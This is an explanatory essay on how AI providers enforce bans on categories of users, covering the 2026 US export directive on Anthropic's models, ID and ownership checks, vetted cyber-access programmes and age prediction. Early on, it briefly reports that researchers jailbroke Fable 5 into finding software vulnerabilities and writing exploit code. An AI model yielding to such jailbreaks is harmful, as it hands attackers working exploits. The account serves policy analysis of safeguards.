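# Enforcing Bans on Categories of Users That an AI Model Cannot Identify

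## What a provider can and cannot know about its users

Companies that run large AI models (providers), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, set rules on who may use the models and for what. Some rules ban whole categories of people or organisations, such as children under a certain age, political campaigns, certain militaries, and firms controlled from certain countries. Providers rarely meet their users, and neither an account nor the text sent through it is good evidence of who is typing. Providers try to enforce the bans by checking documents, asking business customers to police their own users, and guessing who users are from their behaviour, but some banned people get in through someone else's account.

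In June 2026 the US government gave one provider an unusually hard version of this task, and the provider responded by shutting everyone out.

### The directive of 12 June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of vetted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The same day, Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable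 5* (2026) that it was disabling both models for all customers because the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

Lutnick's stated worry was much narrower than his order. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. This worry stemmed from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model past its safeguards) and used it to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models managed the same tasks when the company tested them.

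On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), that dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations named in an annex and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the list at more than 100 US institutions. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 stayed barred. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and on 1 July Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide.

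Anthropic shut out Americans too because, in its words, it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties. Another law firm's account, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), describes the company's position as one about what was feasible "on short notice". With some months to prepare, Anthropic could have asked for passports, and Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* reports speculation that its new identity checks might be used to verify nationality. The episode is therefore strong evidence that a leading provider, on an ordinary day, had no record of its users' nationality that it was willing to act on, but weak evidence that nobody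 can sort users by nationality.

### Role bans, use bans and two kinds of list

The directive was a role ban, a rule that excludes people or organisations for what they are, whatever they ask for. It shut out a Danish accountant who wanted help with a spreadsheet just as it shut out a Russian intelligence officer. A use ban, by contrast, forbids an activity, whoever carries it out. Anthropic had already banned the use of Fable 5 for harmful cybersecurity work, and enforced that ban partly with classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous.

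For a use ban, much of the evidence is in the request. Someone who wants exploit code from a model has to ask for it in some form, even if they disguise the request or split it into pieces. For a role ban, the request may contain no useful evidence, since the accountant's spreadsheet question would be the same whether it came from Denmark or Ohio.

The regulation that Lutnick cited includes both kinds of ban, covering a military-intelligence "end use" or "end user". His order instead applied to all foreign persons, a far larger group that includes military-intelligence users, presumably because people have documents showing their nationality but not their work for an intelligence service. The government and Anthropic settled the matter largely by tightening the use ban. Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour in the Amazon report, and the classifier blocks that technique in more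 than 99% of cases. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing. Commerce then dropped the role ban.

A provider can enforce a role ban with a blocklist, which admits everyone except the people on it, or an allowlist, which admits only the people on it. Someone the provider knows nothing about gets in under a blocklist but not under an allowlist. The order of 12 June was formally a blocklist of foreign persons. But Anthropic could not tell who belonged on it and could not risk admitting unknown foreign persons, so in effect it ran an allowlist with nobody on it. The letter of 26 June added the first hundred or so names to that list.

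Adding each user to an allowlist takes work. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on giving cyber defenders privileged access to AI, describes the process. A defender applies, and the developer, or a third party acting for it, checks the applicant and grants or refuses access, possibly for a limited time. The approved party then has to log in securely, with a hardware key for instance, and for the riskiest models perhaps only from a terminal in a controlled building. OpenAI runs such a scheme, called Trusted Access for Cyber. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the basic approval holds only for a particular person or service, organisation, project, model and product, and verifying an applicant's identity does not by itself give them access to the specialist models.

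An allowlist is workable for a hundred institutions and probably for many thousands of professionals, but it seems unlikely to work for Fable 5, which by Anthropic's count reached hundreds of millions of people. It also does not establish who is behind each listed name. Semafor reported American concern that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China; the concern apparently involved a South Korean telecommunications company. The June letter gave access to all foreign employees of the listed organisations, so the nationality test did not apply to them.

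### One request, from the end user to the model

Much of the difficulty comes from the number of parties between the person who types and the company that runs the model. Take a Brazilian student in Chicago, on a student visa, who uses an app that summarises contracts. She is the end user, the person whose request reaches the model. The app has no model of its own. Its server takes her question, adds instructions, and sends the whole thing through an API, the channel by which other software sends requests to a model. The account holder here is the company that made the app, since the account is in its name. That company may deal with the provider directly, or it may go through a cloud platform such as AWS or Google Cloud, or through a gateway that resells many providers' models. All of these, the app included, are intermediaries. (Some resellers sell access against the provider's terms.)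 Here is what each party typically receives:

| Party | Text | Account | Payment | Network address | History |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| App company | Her question | Her login, often an email address | Her card, if the app charges | Her device's, unless she hides it | What she has done in this app |
| Reseller or cloud platform | Her question plus the app's instructions | The app company's | The app company's | The app's server | The app's traffic |
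| Provider | The same | The app company's or the reseller's | From whichever of them it bills | The last server in the chain | Traffic on that account, while it keeps logs |
| Model | The same | None | None | None | Earlier messages, if the software sends them again |

When a student reaches the model through a chain of other companies, the payment details and network address the provider sees belong to a software company, so the provider loses what look like the best clues to her nationality. If she uses the provider's own chat app, the provider has her email address, her device's network address, her past conversations and perhaps her card details, but someone else, such as her brother, may be using her account.

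Providers have one way to distinguish the end users behind an account, which is for the account holder to attach a code to each request that stands for a single end user. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends such a "safety identifier" and asks developers to hash the username or email address first, scrambling it so that the code doesn't reveal who the person is. For visitors who haven't logged in, developers can use a session code instead. Intermediaries can pass these codes along. Vercel's *Safety Identifiers* documents a field for them in its gateway. OpenRouter, which resells many providers' models, folds the app's code into its own hashed identifier and never forwards the original.

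The identifiers are useful against repeated misuse. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company can block a single identifier without affecting the app's other users, while an app that sends no identifiers risks losing access for everyone. The identifiers help very little in enforcing a ban on a category of users. OpenAI can use them to link requests from the same person, but not to learn that person's nationality, age or military rank, and hashing is meant to withhold such facts. Identifiers are also optional, and each app makes its own, so nothing guarantees that a person banned in one app has the same identifier in another. OpenAI also has to rely on the app to stop a blocked user from opening a new account.

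The model has less information about the user than any of the companies do. OpenAI's sample code puts the user's message in one field and the access key and identifier in others, and only the message is part of the conversation. The model can learn that the student is Brazilian if she mentions it or the app includes it in the instructions, but it cannot verify either source, or her answer if it asks whether she is a US citizen. A model trained to refuse foreign nationals would therefore be acting on unverified claims, while the records that might bear on the question are in the provider's systems around the model or with the app.

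How much user history a provider holds depends on its retention policy. Anthropic required customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it could study jailbreaks, which it called a real drawback with customers. OpenAI lets some organisations opt out of data retention entirely, and adds checks on each of their requests as it arrives.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares identifying the users of a finished model with the customer checks that some policy researchers want for companies that rent out computing power to train models. Training customers are large and identifiable, and they commit to long jobs. A finished model receives an enormous number of small requests, many of them generated by software. A check that is reasonable once per training run may not be reasonable for each request, such as a question about a contract.

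The June order applied to the whole chain. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned client companies that they might have to control API calls, internal tools with a built-in model, autonomous agents, and indirect access by foreign employees or contractors. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* applied the same reasoning to global law firms, which would have to decide which tools each lawyer may use based on citizenship.

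### Errors in both directions

Any test for membership of a hidden category can wrongly flag a permitted user (a false positive) or wrongly let through a banned one (a false negative). The shutdown of 12 June prevented all false negatives on Anthropic's own service, but it made every American customer a false positive. Leaving the models on would have avoided false positives but let through every foreign national who used the service.

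Between those extremes, a provider can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. Anthropic acknowledges this for its cybersecurity classifiers, where the same tradeoff applies to requests instead of people. It sets them to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, as a "safety margin", and it made that margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The classifier it added in June blocks even more harmless coding and debugging work.

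The two errors also harm different parties. If a banned user gets through, the provider may face penalties, as Anthropic would have in June. If the test flags a permitted user, that user suffers most of the harm and may find the decision hard to reverse. OpenAI says in its documentation that it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. A provider under legal threat therefore has good reason to err towards excluding people.

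How far to trust a flag depends on the base rate, the share of all users who belong to the category. Most of the people a decent test flags will belong to the category if it is common, but if it is rare, even a test that wrongly flags only a small fraction of permitted users can flag more of them than banned users. Foreign nationals are common among the users of a model sold worldwide, while foreign military intelligence officers are presumably very rare, so an equally accurate test would give far more trustworthy flags for foreign nationals.

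### Who is in the category, what shows it, and who holds the evidence

Every role ban raises these three questions. All three were difficult in the June case, even though nationality is better documented than most facts about a person.

Who was in the category depended on export law, where "foreign" has a technical meaning. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers these rules, says in its *Deemed Exports FAQs* that the term excludes foreign nationals with a green card and protected persons such as refugees. The category therefore included the Brazilian student but not a Brazilian engineer with a green card. The letter also restricted exports by territory, so an American working from Paris seems to have been covered as well. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether a user who sends a prompt and gets a reply has received an export, and a customer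 had sued on similar grounds a week before Lutnick withdrew the order. The answer affects how many people Anthropic would have had to identify. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that a control on only the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, would have applied only to Anthropic's own foreign staff, whom the company could have identified from its personnel files.

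A passport isn't enough to establish whether a user belongs to a banned category, as the engineer's case shows. The provider also needs immigration papers. A network address shows at best where someone is, and language or writing style shows even less.

Such papers do exist for the student in Chicago, and her university and the immigration authorities have copies. The app has her email address, and Anthropic has an account in the name of the company that made the app.

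## Checking identity, location and ownership

A provider that wants to know more about the student in Chicago has to ask her or rely on someone who has already checked her. The available checks range from ticking a box, which takes a second, to submitting an application with supporting evidence, which can take weeks. Stronger checks are better at keeping out people who lie casually, but they are not always better at enforcing a role ban, because most of them verify something other than the user's role.

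### A box, a network address, a phone and a card

The weakest check is a box that the user ticks to confirm, for example, that she is over 18 or does not live in an excluded country. Anyone can tick it falsely. It is still useful to providers because a user who does so has broken the terms, and the provider can later close her account without arguing about whether she knew the rule.

Checking network location requires no effort from the user. Every request arrives from a network address, and commercial databases map addresses to countries, so a provider can block traffic from places it does not serve. But a virtual private network (VPN), which passes traffic through a server elsewhere, can give someone in Shanghai an address in Tokyo. People in China use VPNs to reach ChatGPT and Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, despite the official blocks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies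 majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*. The check can also block permitted users, such as someone in Oslo whose employer routes its traffic through an office in Hong Kong.

In a phone check, the provider texts a code to a number and the user types it back, which shows that the user could read messages sent to that number at that moment. The country code shows where a phone company issued the number, but emigrants often keep their old number, and anyone can rent a foreign one long enough to receive a code. The check is mostly useful against people who open hundreds of accounts, since each one needs a new number.

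A payment card is better evidence because a bank has usually identified the cardholder. The first digits show which bank issued the card and in which country, and in some countries the bank will also confirm parts of the billing address. But the cardholder may be the user's brother or employer, and a free account needs no card. Anthropic has also asked paying users for ID. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* reports that several users who received identity prompts in November 2026 said they had been paying for a year or longer.

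### Government ID and a live selfie

Anthropic started asking some Claude users for identity documents in April 2026. The user photographs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card. Anthropic does not accept scans, screenshots or photocopies, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. The user may also have to take a live selfie, which software compares with the portrait on the document. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that the data collected includes facial geometry templates, which are sets of measurements of the face.

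If everything matches, the provider has a name and a date of birth, and knows that the document looked genuine and that its holder was probably in front of the camera. It does not know who will use the account the next day, and some people pay others to pass the check for them.

Anthropic has described the trigger for these checks in several ways:

- In April, a spokesperson quoted in Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) spoke of "a small number of cases" where activity looked fraudulent or abusive.
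- In June, another spokesperson, Michael Aciman, said that the checks were for a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and that they gave those users a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026).
- The help page lists access to "certain capabilities" and "routine platform integrity checks", among other things.
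- By November, according to EconoTimes, a check could also follow access from an unsupported region or unauthorised resale.

The privacy policy in force since 8 July permits all of this. It lets Anthropic ask for proof of age or identity "in certain circumstances", and Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* criticizes the company for not explaining what those are. The Miami Herald also found the wording broader than Anthropic's account of it. I think Anthropic gave itself a broad permission and used it narrowly at first, but outsiders cannot confirm that the use is still narrow. As of 12 November, Anthropic had published no totals for checks or closures.

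The policy covers only the consumer plans, Free, Pro and Max. *Updates to our Privacy Policy* exempts Team and Enterprise plans and Anthropic's developer platform (its API). Anthropic verifies some businesses separately, but an employee on a company plan does not normally show a passport, and neither does the student behind the contract app. The ID checks therefore fall mainly on accounts where Anthropic already sees the user's own email address and device, and not on API traffic, where it knows least about the end user.

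OpenAI introduced its ID check for the API a year earlier. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) describes the original version, in which a developer showed a government ID from a supported country to unlock advanced models for an organisation. Each ID could verify only one organisation at a time. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* suggested that OpenAI may have wanted to block developers from hostile countries and to stop one person from acting for several clients. The limit on each ID makes it harder for one person to open many organisations, but it does not stop an organisation from choosing someone who can pass the check. A commenter in *To verify an organization account appears to be as good as impossible*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, made the same point that anyone can get someone else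 to verify for them.

Failing the check has milder consequences at OpenAI than at Anthropic, where some users have lost their accounts after verification. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, an applicant who is turned down keeps their existing access.

### What an ID does not show

An ID shows its holder's date of birth, so it establishes whether a user is a minor, as long as the person who showed it is the person typing. It doesn't help enforce a ban on political campaigns or armies, because a document such as a passport doesn't record whether its holder works for one.

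A verified name can help a little. American campaigns have to report whom they pay, so a provider could search those filings for its users. The search would miss volunteers and the staff of consultancies the campaign hired, and common names would produce many false matches. An officer in a foreign intelligence service will not appear in any list the provider can search.

People can prove that they hold a role more easily than that they don't. A nurse can show that she is a nurse, which is the kind of proof an allowlist requires. A ban on campaign workers would require her to show that she doesn't work for a campaign in the evenings, and she has no document for that.

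Identity documents often don't even show citizenship. Most American states leave it off driving licences, and foreigners on a visa can get one, as Gizmodo pointed out. Both companies accept several types of document, so users can choose the one that reveals least. A passport shows one citizenship, but not whether its holder has another.

Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) collected complaints from Russians who had lost their accounts in October 2026 after showing Russian documents. One was a paying subscriber who reported living in New Zealand, a supported country, on a four-year visa. Others were in Georgia and Armenia. Anthropic's published rules depend on where a user is and who controls their company, and Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found nothing in them that made Russian citizenship a ground for suspension.

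It is unclear whether the passports caused the bans. The timing suggests they did, and the user in New Zealand said the suspension came immediately. But the reports come from people who were angry enough to post, and Chinese passport holders described mixed results to EconoTimes: some lost access, one of them after an initial approval, while others kept it. A simple rule against certain passports would not produce that pattern. One user in Georgia shared an unauthenticated message saying that automated systems had found "a large number of signals" of violations and that staff had reviewed them.

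More likely, though this is speculation, the passport was one signal among several. If Anthropic mostly checks accounts it already suspects of connecting from an excluded country, a passport from that country will seem to confirm the suspicion. For many users the suspicion would be correct, but a Russian who emigrated to Tbilisi and sometimes uses a VPN would be wrongly flagged. A residence permit or a lease would be better evidence than the passport of where that person lives.

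### Company verification and the 50% rule

Verifying a company means matching it to an official record. Anthropic asks for its legal name, address and registration number, along with a photo ID from the applicant. OpenAI may ask for a tax identifier, official documents and proof that the applicant is authorised to act for the business, and its review may include checks against registration or tax records and "compliance or risk screening". A front company with genuine registration papers would pass, because these checks show only that a company exists and that a real person is willing to speak for it, not what its staff will do with the model or who its customers are.

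A registration number also does not show who owns a company, and since 4 September 2025 Anthropic has restricted access partly by ownership. Its terms already barred use from certain regions, including China, but Chinese companies were gaining access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic extended the ban to organisations "whose ownership structures subject them to control" from those regions, wherever they operate. This includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there.

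Anthropic argued that such companies can be legally forced to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, regardless of what the people inside them want. It also feared distillation, the training of a rival model on Claude's answers. Because the rule is a role ban, it excludes even a Singapore subsidiary that only wants help with payroll. The Decoder reports that the rule covers customers who use Claude through cloud platforms, and that an Anthropic executive expected it to cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

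Suppose a manufacturer headquartered in Shenzhen owns 60% of a holding company in Luxembourg, and the holding company owns 70% of a software firm in Singapore. The firm's employees own the rest. The firm applies for an API account. There are two common ways to count the manufacturer's indirect share:

- **Multiply the stakes.** 60% of 70% is 42%, so the Singapore firm falls below the threshold.
- **Go one layer at a time.** The manufacturer has a majority of the holding company, so the holding company counts as Chinese-owned. The holding company has a majority of the Singapore firm, so that counts too. The US Treasury uses this method for its own sanctions rule, with a threshold of 50% or more.

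Anthropic's announcement does not specify a method for calculating indirect ownership. The method may not matter here, because the 50% test is only one part of a wider ban on control. The manufacturer owns 60% of the holding company, so it can normally choose the board, which decides how to vote the holding company's 70% stake in the Singapore firm. The Singapore firm is therefore probably barred, even though the manufacturer's economic share is 42%.

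The answer is less clear if the manufacturer owns 45% of the holding company and hundreds of small investors own the rest. Neither method then gives a majority, but a 45% block usually wins votes when the other owners are scattered. The firm's status would depend on what "control" means, which the announcement doesn't define. An exact 50-50 joint venture also falls outside the numerical test, which requires more than 50%.

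Three records would settle most of the ownership question. The first is the Singapore firm's entry in the national company registry, which Anthropic could find using the registration number. It would show that a Luxembourg holding company owns 70% of the firm. The second is the holding company's own share register. The third is any voting agreement among its shareholders, which could give the manufacturer control with a small stake or deny it control with a large one. The last two are probably held privately. Luxembourg has a register of beneficial owners, but it lists people, not parent companies, and the general public lost access to it after an EU court ruling in 2022.

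Anthropic would therefore have to ask the customer or pay a firm that traces ownership. Its help page does not list ownership papers among what an organisation should have ready, though Anthropic may request them in doubtful cases. If it doesn't, the rule works mainly against well-known groups and firms that answer honestly. A customer that passed the check could also be sold to a barred parent company the next day.

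On 8 October, Anthropic published a revised *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) and a new Supported Regions Policy, both effective from 12 November. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) reported that Russian-controlled organisations would lose access to Claude from that date, including on cloud platforms. Other outlets warned that employees of Russian companies would be cut off even if they worked abroad. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) replied that the rule had been in place since the previous year. Many people thought the rule was new, which suggests that few of them had felt its effects.

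### Applying for vetted access

The most demanding check is an application to a programme that gives approved users a model with fewer safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic each run one for cybersecurity, and Anthropic has another for the life sciences. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is now called Daybreak.

In April 2026 the two companies had quite different policies. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's plan to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams with Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations. They have since moved closer together. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October, is open to individual researchers at its lowest tier, with a target of two days for a decision. These are the tiers as they stood in late 2026:

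| Tier | Who can apply | Main evidence | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | ID or company check, description of security work | Individual approval covers one person |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Proof of a testing record, such as an accreditation | 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems | Authority to test them; review together with the US government | 25 users |
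| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adults | Identity or organisation check; individuals also need a hardware security key | Internal use only |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved businesses | Organisation-level review | Internal use only; newest cyber model needs separate approval |

These programmes require evidence of an applicant's role, which an ID check can't provide. A testing firm applying for Red Team Access can point to a public registry that lists it, and Anthropic wants links it can check independently instead of screenshots. OpenAI requires individuals to have a hardware key, which holds a login credential that nobody can copy to another device. A stolen password is useless without the key, but the owner can still lend the key or let someone else use the computer.

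Some of the evidence is still the applicant's word. Organisations "attest" that they replace access keys weekly and, for the higher tiers, that they run background checks on staff. This is similar to ticking a box, though more is at stake if the answer is false. A small testing firm without an accreditation can qualify with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent client reference or report. A patient intelligence service could assemble all of that, but it would be slow and expensive and would leave names and documents for investigators to find.

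Verification can also fail because of technical errors. After correcting one such error, OpenAI removed access from some individual Daybreak Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again. It apologised but did not say on its help page how many accounts were affected or whether any belonged to people it should have refused.

Both companies restrict what an approved customer may pass on. OpenAI forbids resale, proxying and any use by outside customers. Anthropic allows an approved security firm to use Claude on a client's behalf if the firm gets separate permission and the client sees only finished work that staff have reviewed. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products in which customers can prompt the model themselves. This limit is sensible, because vetting a company does little if its unvetted customers write the prompts.

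Ordinary users have much less patience for paperwork. In *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, Forrester expects some of them to leave over even a simple ID check.

### The privacy objection

People object to the ID checks partly because of the company that runs them. Peter Thiel has invested in both Anthropic and Persona Identities, which runs checks for Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Gizmodo, researchers found early in 2026 that Persona had been checking users' biometric data against government watchlists. The chat platform Discord then dropped a plan to use Persona for age checks. Users who must submit a passport to use Claude might reasonably want to know what other lists their faces will be compared with.

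Anthropic's reply is mostly about contracts. Persona collects and holds the images, while Anthropic sets the rules for their use and retention and can look at the records when needed, such as to review an appeal. Anthropic says it collects only the minimum data and does not train models on it or share it for marketing. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, told a critic on X that the change affected only a small subset of users and had nothing to do with the Fable and Mythos models.

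The promises have an exception for valid legal demands, so they offer little comfort to someone worried about the government. They have also loosened slightly. An earlier version of the help page promised that the data would stay between the user, Persona and Anthropic. The current version replaces Persona with "our fraud prevention partners".

Discord had already shown that user data can leak even under an honest contract. In October 2025 it disclosed that intruders had reached data held by an outside customer-support contractor, which was not Persona, and that about 70,000 users might have had photos of their government IDs exposed. Discord cut off the contractor's access and stressed that the attackers had not broken into its own systems. That is a fair account of who was at fault, but users whose IDs were exposed face the same risk either way.

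The exposed images came from users appealing decisions about their age. Support staff have to review the evidence in an appeal, so copies of the documents must be kept for a while where staff can open them. Anthropic has presented its own ID check as a way to appeal when an account is flagged, so it faces the same problem. Deleting the documents sooner would reduce the risk but make it harder for a wrongly banned user to show that the decision was a mistake.

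Mobile driving licences, the electronic kind that some states issue, may avoid some of this exposure. They can let a holder confirm that she is over 18 without giving her name or address. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI accepts them, probably because their checks depend on photographing a physical card, and a photograph of a phone screen proves very little. To use the privacy feature, the companies would have to read the licence electronically and check the issuing state's digital signature.

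## Estimating whether a user is a minor

An ID is better evidence of a person's age than of their role, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not ask every user for one. They let people state their age at sign-up, use behaviour-based screening to find users who may be younger than they said, and ask only those users for proof. Behaviour-based screening means estimating from activity, text or account data whether someone belongs to a category. Minors are fairly easy to screen for because the category has an exact definition and an adult whom the software flags by mistake can prove their age.

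### Two rules and what their mistakes cost

Anthropic bars anyone under 18 from its consumer service. OpenAI admits users aged 13 and over, and since August 2026 it has given those under 18 a version called ChatGPT for Teens, which has tighter limits on sensitive content and on replies that imitate a friend or partner. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this version applies automatically to anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 and to anyone OpenAI's software estimates to be under 18. Both companies' rules are role bans, but Anthropic's covers the whole product and OpenAI's covers only some functions.

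| Provider | Adult wrongly flagged | Minor missed | Minor correctly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Loses the account until an age check clears it | Uses a product built for adults | Loses the account |
| OpenAI | Keeps the account, with teen limits | Uses the adult version, possibly with ads | Keeps the account, with teen limits |

For most adults, being wrongly flagged as a minor by OpenAI is an irritation, so the company can act on weak evidence. Anthropic closes accounts, which may hold months of someone's work, so it needs better evidence. Even a correct flag has a downside under Anthropic's rule, because a 16-year-old who loses Claude may move to a chatbot with weaker protections, whereas one in ChatGPT for Teens has less reason to leave.

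Anthropic's ban on minors covers only its own consumer services. Under separate guidelines, business customers can offer Claude to minors through the API if they add safeguards, such as age verification and content filters, and tell users that they are talking to an AI. A 15-year-old who is not allowed to open a Claude account can therefore use a homework app built on the same model. Anthropic says it periodically audits these customers, but the app is responsible for checking ages.

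OpenAI's terms exclude children under 13, but its prediction system, as the company describes it, only sorts accounts into under 18 and 18 or over. A ten-year-old flagged as under 18 would presumably get the version for teenagers instead of losing the account.

Other companies have different age rules. Character.AI runs an app for chatting with invented characters. The American non-profit Common Sense Media, which reviews media for families, recommended in *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) that nobody under 18 use it. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by late November but keep some other features for them. Google offers filtered versions of its Gemini chatbot, one for under-13s and one for teenagers. Common Sense Media's *Google's Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025) rated both "High Risk" because they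 seemed to be the adult product with some safety features added. In 2025 Google also began estimating the ages of American account holders, partly from their searches and the kinds of YouTube videos they watch.

The benefit of correctly flagging a minor depends on the version of the product the minor is then given. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, reports a test of more than 4,000 prompts on ChatGPT, about half of them before the August launch and half after. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role play in both periods. On 201 prompts that child psychiatrists had judged to call for a referral to help, the share of replies naming a crisis hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% after it, while the share encouraging the user to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The institute rated the product an unacceptable risk for everyone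 under 18. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two periods, so the teen settings may not have caused these differences. The test also compared two versions of ChatGPT for teenagers, so it doesn't measure what a minor loses by being placed in the adult version.

### How OpenAI predicts age

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on its consumer plans in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) and the company's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, describe the process, which runs roughly like this:

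1. A new user gives an age. Anyone who gives one from 13 to 17 gets the teen protections at once.
2. For other accounts, a model estimates whether the user is under 18. Its inputs include how long the account has existed, the hours at which someone uses it, patterns of use over time, general topics of conversation, and the stated age, which is only one clue among several.
3. If the model's estimate is under 18, the account goes into the teen version. OpenAI also defaults to the safer version when it is not confident or has incomplete information.
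4. ChatGPT then cuts back on graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, depictions of self-harm, sexual, romantic or violent role play, and content that promotes unhealthy dieting or extreme beauty standards.
5. If a new prediction has moved the account out of the adult version, OpenAI emails the user and shows a prompt to verify. The user can take a live selfie or photograph an ID, depending on the country. If the check confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI lifts the protections and stops predicting the account's age.

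None of the clues in step 2 is strong. Pupils are mostly offline during lessons, but so are teachers. A question about middle-school algebra may come from a pupil, a parent or a tutor. OpenAI can infer very little from an account opened last week. The model has to combine many such clues, and OpenAI has not published how much weight each one gets. Before the rollout, OpenAI conceded that even advanced systems would "sometimes struggle to predict age", according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT will guess if you’re a teen*.

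Predictions also change over time, so an update can move someone who has used the adult version for months to the version for minors. Each new prediction is another chance to wrongly flag an adult near the age cutoff, so wrong flags can build up until the people affected verify their age.

OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once the user verifies it. This is good for privacy, and an adult who dislikes the predictions can verify just to stop them. But it also removes a check that might detect a change of user. If a 19-year-old verifies an account and a younger brother then takes it over, the behavioural clues would change, but OpenAI would no longer be looking at them.

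The appeal process is less dependable than OpenAI promised in January, when it said wrongly placed users would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age. On its help page, OpenAI now guarantees this only to adults whom an updated prediction has moved out of the adult version. For others, availability varies by account, and a bug in the mobile apps has shown the verification option to people who cannot use it.

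The Youth AI Safety Institute tested whether the system would detect minors who had registered as adults. Its testers set up several accounts with an age of 19 and wrote as young adolescents, sending about 1,000 different prompts in more than 160 chats over seven days, during and after school hours. They mentioned puberty, locker combinations, summer camp, and needing a parent's permission or a lift. Some said they were 13 and in middle school. ChatGPT's replies referred to this and gave the correct age, but OpenAI moved none of the accounts to the teen version and asked none of the testers for proof of age.

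A week may be too short for a system that relies on patterns over time, and the institute tested only a few accounts, all from the San Francisco Bay Area. The institute also discloses in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) that it gets some of its money from makers of technologies it evaluates. Still, a plain statement of age is about the best evidence that text can offer, and here it had no visible effect. The result also seems inconsistent with the cautious default in step 3. After a week of childish conversation on a new account, the user's age would seem to be in doubt, yet these accounts stayed in the adult version. Either the system gave a lot of weight to the stated age of 19, or OpenAI applies the default more narrowly than its January post implies.

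Moving an account because of one sentence could misclassify an adult, such as a novelist writing as a 13-year-old or a teacher pasting in a pupil's essay. OpenAI could instead respond to such a sentence by asking for the user's age again, which would take the novelist a few seconds.

### Anthropic's flags and account closures

Anthropic checks conversations for statements by users that they are minors, the kind of statement that OpenAI seems to have ignored. All users must affirm at sign-up that they are 18 or over. In late 2025 Anthropic explained that if a user then mentions being younger in a conversation, a classifier flags it for review, and the company closes accounts that it confirms belong to minors. The review matters because the words that trigger the classifier may not be the user's own.

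Most teenagers never mention their age, and a pupil who loses an account after writing "I'm 15" will probably leave that out next time. Anthropic was therefore developing a second classifier for subtler signs in conversation. By May 2026, Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* referred more broadly to "indicators of minor activity", without listing them, so some version of this screening may already be running.

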